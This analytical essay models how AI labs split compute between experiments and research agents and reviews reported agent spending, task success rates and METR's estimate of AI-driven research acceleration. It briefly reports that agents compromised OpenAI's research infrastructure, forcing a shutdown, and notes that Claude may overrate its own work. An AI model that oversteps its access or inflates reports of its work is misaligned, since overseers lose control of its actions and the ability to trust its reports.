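### The best split for a fixed amount of compute

Suppose a lab has already set aside compute for customers and final training runs, and has an amount C left for research. It can use this compute for experiments, E, or for agents, I, so E + I = C. It employs H researchers, and each unit of compute it gives to agents provides as much labour as θ researchers. If agents and researchers do the same kind of work, total labour is H + θI. Let research output be

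Y = E^β × (H + θI)^(1−β).

This is the Cobb–Douglas function again, with β as the weight of experiments. If β is 0.7, increasing experiment compute by 1% raises output by about 0.7%.

Moving a little compute from experiments to agents reduces output through E and raises it through labour. At the best split, the loss and the gain are equal:

β/(C − I) = (1 − β)θ/(H + θI).

Multiplying out gives (1 − β)θC − βH = θI, and dividing by θC gives the best share for agents:

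I/C = (1 − β) − βH/(θC).

If a lab's research output is proportional to (experiment compute)^β × (research labour)^(1 − β), the share of compute it should give agents to maximise output is (1 − β) − βH/(θC). Here H is the number of human researchers, and θC is the number of researchers whose work agents could do if they had all the research compute. If the share is negative, the lab should give agents nothing. With β = 0.7, H = 1,000 and θC = 10,000, the share is 0.3 − 0.07, or 23%. The agents then do the work of 2,300 researchers, which raises total labour from 1,000 to 3,300. Experiments lose 23% of their compute, but output rises by 19%.

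The next table gives the best share for other values.

| Agent labour if all research compute ran agents | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the researchers' | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 times | 45% | 23% | 1% |
| 100 times | 49.5% | 29% | 9% |

With β at 0.7, a lab should give agents no compute until θC is more than 2.3 times the number of researchers, so it should not use weak agents even if it can afford them. As agents improve, their share of compute approaches 30% but never exceeds it, because experiments remain valuable however much labour the lab has.

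A lab doesn't have to get the split exactly right. In the example, output rises by 19% at the best share, by 18% if agents get 30% of the compute, and by 17.5% if they get 15%. But output rises by only 9% if agents get 5%, and if they get 60%, it is about 6% lower than with no agents.

The numbers are only an illustration. No lab has published a value for θ, and nobody can measure research output on a single scale. β is close to the 67% of spending that Ho and Whitfill guessed OpenAI puts into compute.

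The formula also assumes that an hour of agent labour can replace any hour of a researcher's work. In practice, agents probably start with the tasks they do best, so θ falls as a lab gives them more compute. The time researchers have for checking also limits how much agent labour the lab can use. Both effects make the best share smaller.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same weights, and the lab's position without agents as the starting point, the best share would be 9% instead of 23%. Making the agents ten times as productive would then lower the share to 5%, because the lab would soon have all the labour its experiments could use. With an elasticity of 2, the best share would be 61%.

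### How the example compares with other estimates

With 23% of the compute going to agents, the lab spends about 3.3 times as much on experiments. Informal estimates put the ratio at five or more once agents do much of the research, which would leave agents at most a sixth of the compute.

One rough calculation gives a much higher ratio. Fifty agents that each write 70 tokens a second for a quarter of the time would produce about 28 billion tokens a year, at a cost of about $410,000 if a million tokens cost $15. Giving a researcher 2,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each would cost $35 million a year, or 85 times as much. The calculation leaves out the text that agents read, which is often their largest cost, and it assumes a very generous supply of GPUs for one person.

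AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading lab automating its research would use 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers, 35% for experiments, 20% for synthetic data, and about 20% each for training runs and outside customers. The AI researchers would then get about 13–22% of the compute that they and the experiments use together. In METR's NanoGPT runs, tokens accounted for 10–30% of the cost in most cases.

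In all these estimates, most of the compute goes to experiments, but none of them comes from a lab's records. The METR runs are the only measurement, and they involved very small experiments and no human researchers.

### Why wages drop out

The formula for the best split doesn't include wages, because a lab with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of compute pays the same total however it divides the chips. The lab in the example should give agents 23% of its research compute whether its researchers cost $150 or $750 an hour.

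This conflicts with the earlier calculations, in which a higher wage always justified spending more on each attempt. Those calculations assume that the lab can turn saved hours into money, for example by hiring fewer people, or that an hour of a researcher's time is worth its wage. If neither is true, the hour is worth whatever it adds to research, which depends on how much labour and compute the lab already has.

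High pay can be a reason to use fewer agents if it reflects ability. Suppose the lab's researchers are twice as productive as in the example, so agents using all its compute could do the work of only 5,000 of them. The best share of compute for agents then falls from 23% to 16%, because the researchers already supply more labour. A lab that divided the cost of an agent by its researchers' wages would instead conclude that it should use more agents.

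Wages matter again once the lab can move money between staff and chips. Suppose the research compute in the example costs $10 billion a year. Since it could supply the labour of 10,000 researchers, a researcher's year of work costs $1 million when agents do it. The lab would do best to spend 70% of its money on experiments and 30% on whichever kind of labour is cheaper. Agents would be cheaper than staff at Anthropic's average cost of $1.28 million a year, but more expensive than a junior researcher at $300,000. Real labs need both, because agents are cheaper for some tasks and people are cheaper for others.

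In the model, one more researcher would add as much output as $4.3 million of extra compute if the lab used no agents. If the lab spent the best share of its compute on agents, one more researcher would add as much as $1 million of compute, which is the cost of agents that could do the same work. Agents that are close substitutes for researchers would therefore reduce what a lab is willing to pay for another researcher.

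A lab can save only a limited amount on staff. Cutting a tenth of Anthropic's third-quarter personnel cost would save $170 million, enough to buy about 1.7% more compute. The cash part of the saving alone would buy about 0.6% more. In the example, each 1% of extra research compute is worth as much as 100 researchers, a tenth of the staff. But the people who find the best uses for the chips would probably be the hardest to replace.

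### How far money can buy more chips

Over a year or more, a lab can buy a lot of compute. Anthropic's spending on it grew fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023, while OpenAI's grew threefold. A lab that plans several years ahead can therefore choose between spending on salaries and spending on chips, but within a few weeks it mostly has to work with the chips it has.

Frontier labs use a minority of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, so a lab with enough money could outbid some other users. Increasing the total supply would be harder. Capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI expects that sharply accelerating compute production would require dramatic changes to the economy. If every lab tried to replace staff with agents at once, higher chip prices could absorb much of the savings.

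Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, enough for more than three years of compute at the third-quarter rate. It had also committed roughly $800 billion to future compute, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more. Forlini puts the commitments lower, at $542 billion to $567 billion. The difference is close to the combined value of Anthropic's SpaceX deals and data-centre leases, about $246 billion.

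Much of this compute will arrive years after Anthropic signed for it. Contracts for $125–150 billion of capacity begin between 2028 and 2031. A 20-year lease on a site in Kentucky, described by capefearadvisors, will provide its power in late 2027 and early 2028. If Anthropic doesn't hire a researcher today, the money it saves may buy no extra chips for another year or two.

Some contracts are more flexible. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity until May 2029, but either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore reduce its compute fairly quickly if agents turned out to be less useful than expected, but SpaceX could also take the chips back.

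Suppliers can also limit how much compute a lab gets. Amazon, Google and Microsoft provide most of Anthropic's compute and also compete with it, and Anthropic warned investors that they might put their own needs first. Anthropic has begun leasing data centres itself to depend less on these suppliers, with payments of $125.2 billion over five years.

### What happened when OpenAI restricted its best model

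OpenAI's reallocation of GPUs in August 2026 fits its view that compute limits progress. The company restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. About 85% of the GPUs this freed from reinforcement learning went to other models, and OpenAI also reports that the number of GPUs assigned to those models rose by 17.2%.

The number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59%, so these models must have been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the workloads OpenAI analysed. Total GPU use fell by only about 2%, so researchers had other work ready.

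We can't tell from this how valuable the other work was. OpenAI had to pay for the GPUs anyway, so even a poor experiment was better than leaving them idle. If an hour on Astra was worth $100 to OpenAI and an hour on the next-best job was worth $90, the restriction cost OpenAI $10 an hour. If the next-best job was worth $20, it cost OpenAI $80 an hour, even though the GPUs were just as busy.

An earlier restriction had a larger effect. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training jobs after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with tighter controls. Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work. In August researchers could switch to other models in an environment that still worked, but in July the problem affected the environment itself. Chips can therefore lose much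 of their value while people rebuild the systems that use them, though agents might speed up that work.

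## What labs spend on agents for each researcher

The most detailed public figures on how much a frontier lab's researchers use agents come from OpenAI, which released them in September and November 2026. In both releases, OpenAI valued tokens at API prices, which are probably several times its own costs.

### How use grew during 2026

OpenAI's median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. The investor Tunguz puts median use at $14 a day in late March, and 凤凰网's *一天烧7000美元！OpenAI研究员疯狂用AI写代码* (2026) gives $162 for July. OpenAI reported more than $600 for mid-August, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) puts the median at $2,400 by October.

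Some people use agents far more than this. In mid-August, a tenth of researchers used more than $7,000 of tokens a day. By November, Udinmwen was reporting that top researchers used up to $23,000 a day.

| Time in 2026 | Median researcher, per day | Heaviest users, per day | Agent-workdays per researcher, per day | Median over 250 working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | $14 | Not available | Under 1 | $3,500 |
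| July | $162 | Not available | Not available | $40,500 |
| Mid-August | Over $600 | Over $7,000 | 3.1 | Over $150,000 |
| October | $2,400 | Up to $23,000 | 5.7 | $600,000 |

Emberson found that spending was doubling roughly every month, and the fourfold rise between August and October fits that pace. Willison (2026) guesses that a jump in late July came from researchers getting access to GPT-6 Astra. A new model can raise spending because researchers give it more work or because its tokens cost more. But higher prices can't explain most of the growth. OpenAI reports that median token use in its research department grew 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, compared with 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal.

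OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or provide support, so the median could differ from the median for people who design and run experiments. The figures also leave out some agent use because researchers' tools change quickly.

OpenAI's total bill depends on average use per researcher, which is much higher than the median. In mid-August, the top tenth of researchers each used at least $7,000 a day, and the next 40% each used at least $600. Even if the bottom half used nothing, the average was at least 0.1 × 7,000 + 0.4 × 600, or $940 a day. If the spread was similar in October, the average was then at least $3,760 a day, or $940,000 over 250 working days.

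### What running time measures

OpenAI also reports that before June 2026 its agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. In October the average was 5.7 per researcher, which The Rundown AI describes as an elevenfold increase.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 agent-workdays are 24.8 hours of running time, and that this doesn't mean one AI did three days of human research. October's figure comes to 45.6 hours per researcher, or about two agents running day and night. In June, the top 1% of daily users across OpenAI ran agents for more than 60 hours a day. Four months later, the average researcher had reached about three-quarters of that.

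The count includes subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of its task, so one request can add many hours. In October, more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day. Few people could follow four agents closely, so researchers probably check only part of the agents' work.

Running time is also a poor measure of work done. An agent can run for hours on a task it can't complete, and a faster agent needs less time than a slower one to do the same job.

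Dividing October's median of $2,400 by the average of 45.6 hours gives roughly $53 per agent-hour, though this mixes a median with an average. Using the estimated average of at least $3,760 instead gives at least $82. The same calculations for August give $24 and $38, so an agent-hour cost about twice as much in October. More expensive models, higher reasoning effort or wider use of fast modes could explain the rise.

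An agent-hour costs $53 and a researcher's hour costs $500 or more, but the two are not equivalent because agents work faster than people and often fail. The price of an agent-hour is useful mainly for working out how much of a researcher's time it has to save. To be worth $53, an agent-hour has to save just over six minutes for a researcher who costs $500 an hour, or 21 minutes for one who costs $150 an hour.

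### Agent use beside pay

Part of OpenAI's November report compares agent use with human labour costs. Public figures allow a rough version of this comparison, but the result depends on whether we count researchers' stock and how we value tokens. We can value tokens at the API price or at the lab's own cost, which was between a fifth and two fifths of the API price in the earlier example.

The next table uses October's median of $600,000 a year and expresses it as a percentage of what different people cost.

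| Person | Cost per year | Agent use at API prices | Agent use at the lab's own cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researcher | $300,000 | 200% | 40–80% |
| Average Anthropic employee, without stock | $475,000 | 126% | 25–51% |
| Typical frontier researcher | $1 million | 60% | 12–24% |
| Average OpenAI employee, with $200,000 in salary | $1.7 million | 35% | 7–14% |

Depending on these choices, the median researcher's agents cost between one-fourteenth as much as a person and twice as much. The last row is the most relevant for OpenAI, because stock is a real cost and OpenAI's pay is high. The percentages for the whole research organisation would be higher, because the average researcher uses at least 1.5 times as much as the median one.

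A researcher who costs $850 an hour, about OpenAI's average, would have to save 2 hours 50 minutes a day with agents to cover $2,400 of daily tokens at API prices, or 34 to 68 minutes at the lab's own cost. These are the savings left after subtracting the time spent explaining tasks and checking results. A junior researcher at $150 an hour would have to save 16 hours a day at API prices, which is possible only if the agents do work that the researcher would never have had time for.

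Agents probably still take a small share of OpenAI's compute. Suppose its research organisation has 2,000 people who each use $940,000 of tokens a year, the estimated minimum average for October. The total is about $1.9 billion at API prices, or $0.4 billion to $0.75 billion at the lab's own cost. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so agents would take about 1% of that at its own cost. If that share doubled every month, it would reach 16% after four months, so spending per researcher can't keep growing at this rate for long unless the cost per token falls quickly.

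### What staff would give up for agents

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about how much they value agents. In a hypothetical choice, the median respondent was willing to give up 40% of their team to use frontier agents for three months, The Rundown AI reports.

Suppose a team of ten gives up four people for three months, and agents fully make up for the lost work. If output is proportional to the number of people, each of the remaining six has to do as much as 1.67 people did before. At $1 million a year each, the four people would have cost $1 million over the three months. If the other six use agents at October's median rate, their tokens cost $900,000 at API prices, or between $180,000 and $360,000 at the lab's own cost. Replacing the four people with agents would therefore roughly break even at API prices and save the lab $640,000 to $820,000 at its own cost.

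The answer may also reflect that extra people add little when compute is scarce. Suppose labour has a weight of 0.3 in the team's output and experiments 0.7, as in the earlier example of dividing compute. If the six remaining people keep all the team's GPUs, losing four colleagues cuts output by only 14%. The agents would then have to raise output by 17% to make up for the loss, rather than 67% as in the first calculation. A respondent who expected more GPUs per person might accept the trade even if agents were only moderately useful.

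If the four people leave for good, the respondents value three months of agents far more highly than the calculation suggests. The meaning of the trade also depends heavily on whether the team gives up 40% of its staff to have agents at all or to replace last year's agents with the latest ones.

The choice was hypothetical, so respondents did not have to name the four colleagues or finish a project without them, and they presumably assumed that they would keep their own jobs. People who like agents may also have been more willing to take part. On the other hand, some respondents may have given a low number because a high one would suggest that their colleagues are easy to replace.

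The survey is still useful evidence that people who work with agents every day see them as more than a minor convenience. A lab could get better evidence by giving each team one budget to spend on staff, tokens or GPU time and seeing what the teams buy.

### Other labs and Nvidia

Anthropic's use seems to have grown earlier than OpenAI's. In April 2026, its staff's use of Claude, valued at list prices, exceeded the company's spending on their pay, excluding stock, for the first time. If cash pay per employee was about the same then as in the third quarter, $475,000 a year, the average employee used about $1,900 of tokens per working day. OpenAI's median researcher used only $14 a day in late March.

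Much of this gap may come from how the two figures are calculated. Anthropic's is an average over the whole company, so a few very heavy users can raise it a lot, while OpenAI's is a median, which doesn't depend on how heavy their use is. Anthropic's total may also include automated jobs not tied to a particular employee. But unless these factors explain nearly all of the gap, Anthropic's staff were using agents much more heavily than OpenAI's that spring.

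Bryan Catanzaro is vice president of applied deep learning at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI labs use. He told Axios in April that his team's compute costs were "far beyond the costs of the employees" (Fortune, 2026). Many people have taken this as evidence that agents now cost more than the staff who use them.

Catanzaro's remark is too vague to support that. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's VP of deep learning* notes that he didn't specify whether he meant the total cost or the cost for an average worker. He also spoke of compute in general, which for a research team includes training runs and experiments. A researcher who uses 64 GPUs around the clock at $2 an hour each costs about $1.1 million a year in compute without running any agents.

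Some heavy users still want more compute. Catanzaro told Fortune (2026) that his team's main complaint was that it wanted higher limits and more GPUs, and that finding more compute was one of his main jobs. This shows that compute is scarce at Nvidia but not how much an extra GPU would add, because people ask for more of something they don't pay for even when it is worth little.

Meta announced in an early 2026 memo that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and drop plans to fill 6,000 open positions, partly to offset its other investments. The company was spending heavily on data centres at the time, so we can't conclude that it was replacing these employees with agents.

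### Why ordinary companies limit spending

An ordinary company pays cash for tokens, usually at or below the API price, and its staff cost less than an AI lab's. OpenAI's average stock award is 34 times the typical figure for 18 other large technology companies before they listed their shares, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis reported by TechSpot. A software engineer at $120 an hour costs $960 a day, so $2,400 of tokens a day would cost two and a half times as much.

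Axios reported, according to Futurism, that the finance chief of an unnamed company accidentally ran up half a billion dollars in Claude fees in a single month. That is about what 10,000 people would spend in a month at the median for OpenAI's researchers in October.

Earlier in 2026, some companies encouraged staff to use as much AI as possible and ranked them by how much they used. This led to "tokenmaxxing", in which people tried to use many tokens with little regard for what they produced. By the summer, 凤凰网 reports, more companies had found that the productivity gains might not justify the cost. Meta and Amazon were among those that pulled back.

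Ordinary companies and OpenAI could both be right. At OpenAI's pay and internal costs, saving an hour a day can justify using an agent whose tokens would cost $2,400 at list prices, while an ordinary employer would lose well over $2,000 on the same use. But tokenmaxxing shows that people can use a lot of tokens for reasons other than their value, so OpenAI's own figures also call for caution.

### Whether high spending shows high value

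Researchers who choose to use $2,400 of tokens a day may get less than $2,400 of value from them, because they don't pay for the tokens and OpenAI sets no limit on how much AI its staff use. Economists often infer that customers value a product at least as much as they pay for it, but that inference requires the users to be the ones paying.

A researcher who doesn't pay for tokens has a reason to keep using them until they stop being useful, even when they cost the lab more than they save. Suppose a researcher's time is worth $500 an hour. At API prices, the first $400 of tokens each day saves two hours, the next $800 saves one hour, and the last $1,200 saves half an hour. If the lab pays API prices, only the first $400 is worthwhile. If the tokens cost the lab 30% of the API price, the next $800 is also worthwhile, because it costs $240 and saves $500. The last $1,200 still isn't, because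 it costs $360 and saves $250.

In this example, the lab still gains, since it spends $720 and saves $1,750. It would gain slightly more if the researcher stopped at half the tokens. So when spending is high, agents can be very useful on average even if much of the use is wasteful.

The researcher's time puts some limit on waste, because every agent needs instructions and someone has to read the results. This limit weakens as agents start more subagents, which use tokens without taking up more of the researcher's time.

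The gap between list price and cost also matters. OpenAI tracks its "compute margin", which Fortune (2025) describes as the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. A company with a compute margin of 70% spends 30 cents of each dollar of revenue on running those models. Many customers also pay less than the API price. Futurism cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription can cost OpenAI as much as $14,000 if the customer uses it fully. If that estimate values tokens at API prices, such a customer pays about 1.4% of the list price.

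OpenAI also has a commercial interest in these figures, because it sells the agents its researchers use. It gives the 3.1 agent-workdays as an example of what its own team does in an essay about how customers can spend more as they find more value. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots* makes a similar point about OpenAI's report that almost 98% of its employees use its agent, Codex. This commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about which figures OpenAI chooses to publish, but not to think they are false. OpenAI has also published agents' low success rates on some kinds of work.

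Researchers' falling use of human support is evidence of agents' value that doesn't depend on spending. OpenAI's researchers used to ask for technical help in an internal channel run by people. Daily new posts there have fallen by more than half since January 2026, and OpenAI knows of no other human support channel that has taken over the questions. Several teams that held office hours for researchers saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Researchers could get help from colleagues for free, so they probably chose agents because the answers were faster or better. Agents also saved time for the people who used to reply.

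Epoch AI provides outside evidence on output. It had AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to make each change that 41 core contributors made to the public version of Codex. By these estimates, on 8% of the days when a contributor added code in the second quarter of 2026, that person's changes would have taken more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier.

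Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. If an agent writes a feature that would have taken a person 30 hours, but the team would never have spent more than five hours on it, the agent saved at most five hours of work.

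## Whether agents replace researchers or add to them

When agents save researchers time, a lab can get more research from the same staff (augmentation) or the same research from fewer staff (replacement). A growing lab can also keep all its staff but hire fewer people than it would have without agents, in which case agents do work that new employees would have done.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

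Economists who study automation often treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask which tasks a machine can take over. Epoch AI's list of research tasks applies this idea to AI labs.

Suppose a research result takes 100 hours of work, and a lab is willing to pay $60,000 for that work, or $600 an hour. Agents take over 60 hours of it for $3,000 in tokens, and the researcher spends five hours checking their work. The result now takes 45 hours of the researcher's time, and the lab could pay up to $57,000 for that time, or about $1,270 an hour. The tasks left to people have become more valuable because each hour spent on them produces more than twice as much research.

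Researchers' remaining hours become more valuable as agents take over more of the job. If agents did all but one hour of a job for $5,000, that hour could be worth up to $55,000. Once agents can do the last hour too, a person can't charge more for it than the agents cost, about $50 an hour. Researchers are therefore in the strongest position when agents can do all but one task that the lab can't do without.

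If agents take over a share s of the hours that each result requires, output per researcher rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). The lab then needs more researchers if its total output grows by more than this factor, and fewer if it grows by less. The table shows how many researchers a lab that started with 100 would need, not counting the time they spend checking the agents' work.

| Share of hours agents take over | Output × 1.5 | Output × 3 | Output × 10 |
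|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 113 | 225 | 750 |
| 50% | 75 | 150 | 500 |
| 75% | 38 | 75 | 250 |
| 90% | 15 | 30 | 100 |
| 99% | 2 | 3 | 10 |

A lab short of chips for experiments is closer to the left-hand column, because it can't produce many more results however much time its staff save. The same agents could therefore lead one lab to hire and another to cut staff.

The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Agents would then be doing 99% or 99.9% of the work. Anthropic sees itself on this path. At 99%, a lab with 5,000 employees would have to do 100 times as much work to keep them all busy.

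### Why senior and junior researchers may fare differently

Suppose an experiment takes 10 hours from a senior researcher, who chooses it and judges the result, and 40 hours from junior researchers, who write the code and watch the runs. A senior researcher working 40 hours a week can direct four experiments a week, which is enough work for four juniors. If agents take over 30 of the 40 junior hours and half of the senior hours, the senior researcher can direct eight experiments a week, but these need only two juniors.

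At $750 an hour for the senior researcher and $150 for a junior, the staff time for each experiment used to cost $13,500. If the lab is still willing to spend that much, and each experiment now takes $1,000 for agents and $1,500 for juniors, it could pay the senior researcher up to $11,000 for five hours, or $2,200 an hour. Rival labs that want the same person could push pay towards that figure. Juniors gain much less because there are now half as many jobs for them and plenty of people to fill those jobs.

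If the lab has only enough chips for four experiments a week, it needs half of the senior researcher's time and one junior researcher instead of four. In that case, agents could also reduce demand for senior researchers.

Agents can also take over some of what experienced staff do. OpenAI's researchers now ask agents many technical questions they used to ask colleagues, so a new employee may need less help from senior engineers. Some juniors could use agents to do work that once required more experience. If agents also got better at judging research ideas, senior researchers would have less of an advantage.

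People learn research judgement partly by doing routine research, so if every lab hires fewer juniors, there will be fewer experienced researchers to hire in five or ten years. A single lab that cuts junior hiring can still recruit experienced people from its rivals. Labs therefore have a reason to keep training juniors, unless they expect agents to have good research judgement by then.

### Which research tasks OpenAI's agents complete

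OpenAI's October 2026 figures only partly fit a division between routine junior work and difficult senior work. Agents' 79% success rate at monitoring training runs fits it, but their 25% rate at writing code that serves models to users doesn't, because this coding is still hard for agents even though it isn't research direction. For now, an engineer who builds inference systems is therefore harder to replace than someone who monitors training runs.

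OpenAI estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The Rundown AI points out that researchers also changed what they delegated, so better models and better choices of task could both explain the rise.

Researchers could raise agents' success rate substantially just by choosing better which tasks to delegate. Suppose agents succeed on 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If the share of delegated tasks that are easy rises from 26% to 72%, the overall success rate doubles from 23% to 46%, even though the agents are no better. But changes in delegation could also have lowered the success rate. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were handing over longer and more high-level tasks, which would tend to have that effect.

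Results on the longer tasks give some evidence of real improvement. In Ord's first model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. A 46% rate at three hours would imply 21% at six hours, but OpenAI found 35%. In March the rate on the longer tasks was 57% of the rate on the shorter ones, and by October it was 76%. Agents' reliability seems to fall less than it used to as tasks get longer, unless researchers have become better at picking long tasks that suit agents.

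For its January to July figures, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success is probably hardest to classify when a task calls for judgement, such as deciding whether a new idea is promising, so the published success rates may reflect well-defined work better than research as a whole.

People outside OpenAI are also giving agents longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, is a study of people who use OpenAI's agent, Codex. The share of individual users who had asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. These figures show what people ask agents to do, and the agents may have failed at many of the longer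 tasks.

In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Like interns, the agents still depend on more experienced people, who often have to intervene in longer tasks. Little of the agents' output is high-level planning, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

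The researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November report criticised agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning careless work that looks finished. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI asked about, but said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

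These interviews suggest that agents have started to contribute to the design of new models as well as to coding. The evidence is thin, because it comes from a few ideas and the people interviewed may disagree about who deserves credit for them. But if the trend continues, it would affect the work that makes senior researchers expensive.

### What Anthropic means by work that Claude leads

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task when it completes most of the task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. This is close to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, one level below full automation. In one of Anthropic's examples, described by The Rundown AI, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired and tested it, and asked an engineer whether to deploy the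 fix.

Anthropic weights each task by the time people spend on that kind of work. Some of the ratings come from Claude, which might overrate its own work. People might also overrate or underrate it, so the change since February is probably more reliable than the exact percentage.

Anthropic's 26% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%. OpenAI measures how often agents succeed on the tasks researchers give them, while Anthropic measures the share of all its research work that Claude leads. If a lab's researchers gave agents only a tenth of their work and the agents always succeeded, the lab would score 100% on OpenAI's measure and at most 10% on Anthropic's.

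Suppose Claude leads 26% of the work, and supervising that work takes people a tenth of the original time. For every 100 hours of work, people still do 74 hours themselves and supervise for 2.6 hours, so each person gets only about 1.3 times as much done. If Claude also halves the time for the other tasks, the total falls to 39.6 hours, and each person gets about 2.5 times as much done. Claude's help with tasks that people still lead may therefore matter more than the tasks it leads.

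The share of work that Claude leads could keep rising. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as the first quarter of tasks. Labs probably give agents the easiest tasks first, so progress could slow, though the models are improving quickly.

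### What the growth in code measures

Claude's share of Anthropic's code is much higher than its share of the research. In mid-2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code, and Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude's share of code contributions in September was over 90%. But writing code is only part of the job. If an engineer spends 30% of the week on it, an agent that wrote all the code instantly would make the engineer at most 1.43 times as productive.

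In the second quarter of 2026, each Anthropic engineer contributed about eight times as many lines of code a day as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it counts lines regardless of quality. By the third quarter, according to the filing, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level, though that does not mean engineers were 45 times as productive.

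The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time.

Suppose reviewing one engineer's code used to take a colleague four hours a week. With eight times as much code, an equally careful review would take 32 hours, and with 45 times as much it would take 180 hours, more than there are in a week. Anthropic must be reviewing much of its code less thoroughly, using AI to review it, or writing more code that needs little review. If AI takes over more of the reviewing, people will lose another task, but if it can't review reliably, people who review code well will be worth more to the lab.

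Anthropic's coding test results look better than OpenAI's. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

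Each company chose its own tasks and definition of success, so the 76% and OpenAI's 25% don't show that Claude is the better engineer. The speed test also has a clear score, which makes it much easier for an agent than most engineering. The results suggest that success rates on coding can rise very quickly, so a low rate on one kind of work may not protect the people who do it for long.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

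How much AI speeds up research matters more to a lab than how much work it does. METR tried to measure this speedup at Anthropic, using internal information that outsiders rarely get (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR looked at staff surveys but didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

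METR based its main estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That is about two years' worth of progress in a year at the earlier rate.

The estimate depends on how METR analysed the scores, and other reasonable choices gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the 1.4 estimate would be misleading. METR concluded that the rate of progress had probably about doubled, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

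Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so outsiders who rely on released models may notice an acceleration late.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this attribution substantially uncertain. Progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, and on that estimate AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, progress would have been about 1.18 times as fast as before, so AI made research about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

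METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but it thinks factors besides AI probably contributed in late 2025. Hiring may be one of them, since Anthropic's workforce was growing very quickly. METR examined headcount, but it had no comparable lab without AI to show what would have happened otherwise. Benchmark scores may also be a poor measure of progress, because Anthropic's models are close to the maximum on many of the tests, and the tests consist of well-specified tasks, which are easier to train for than open-ended work.

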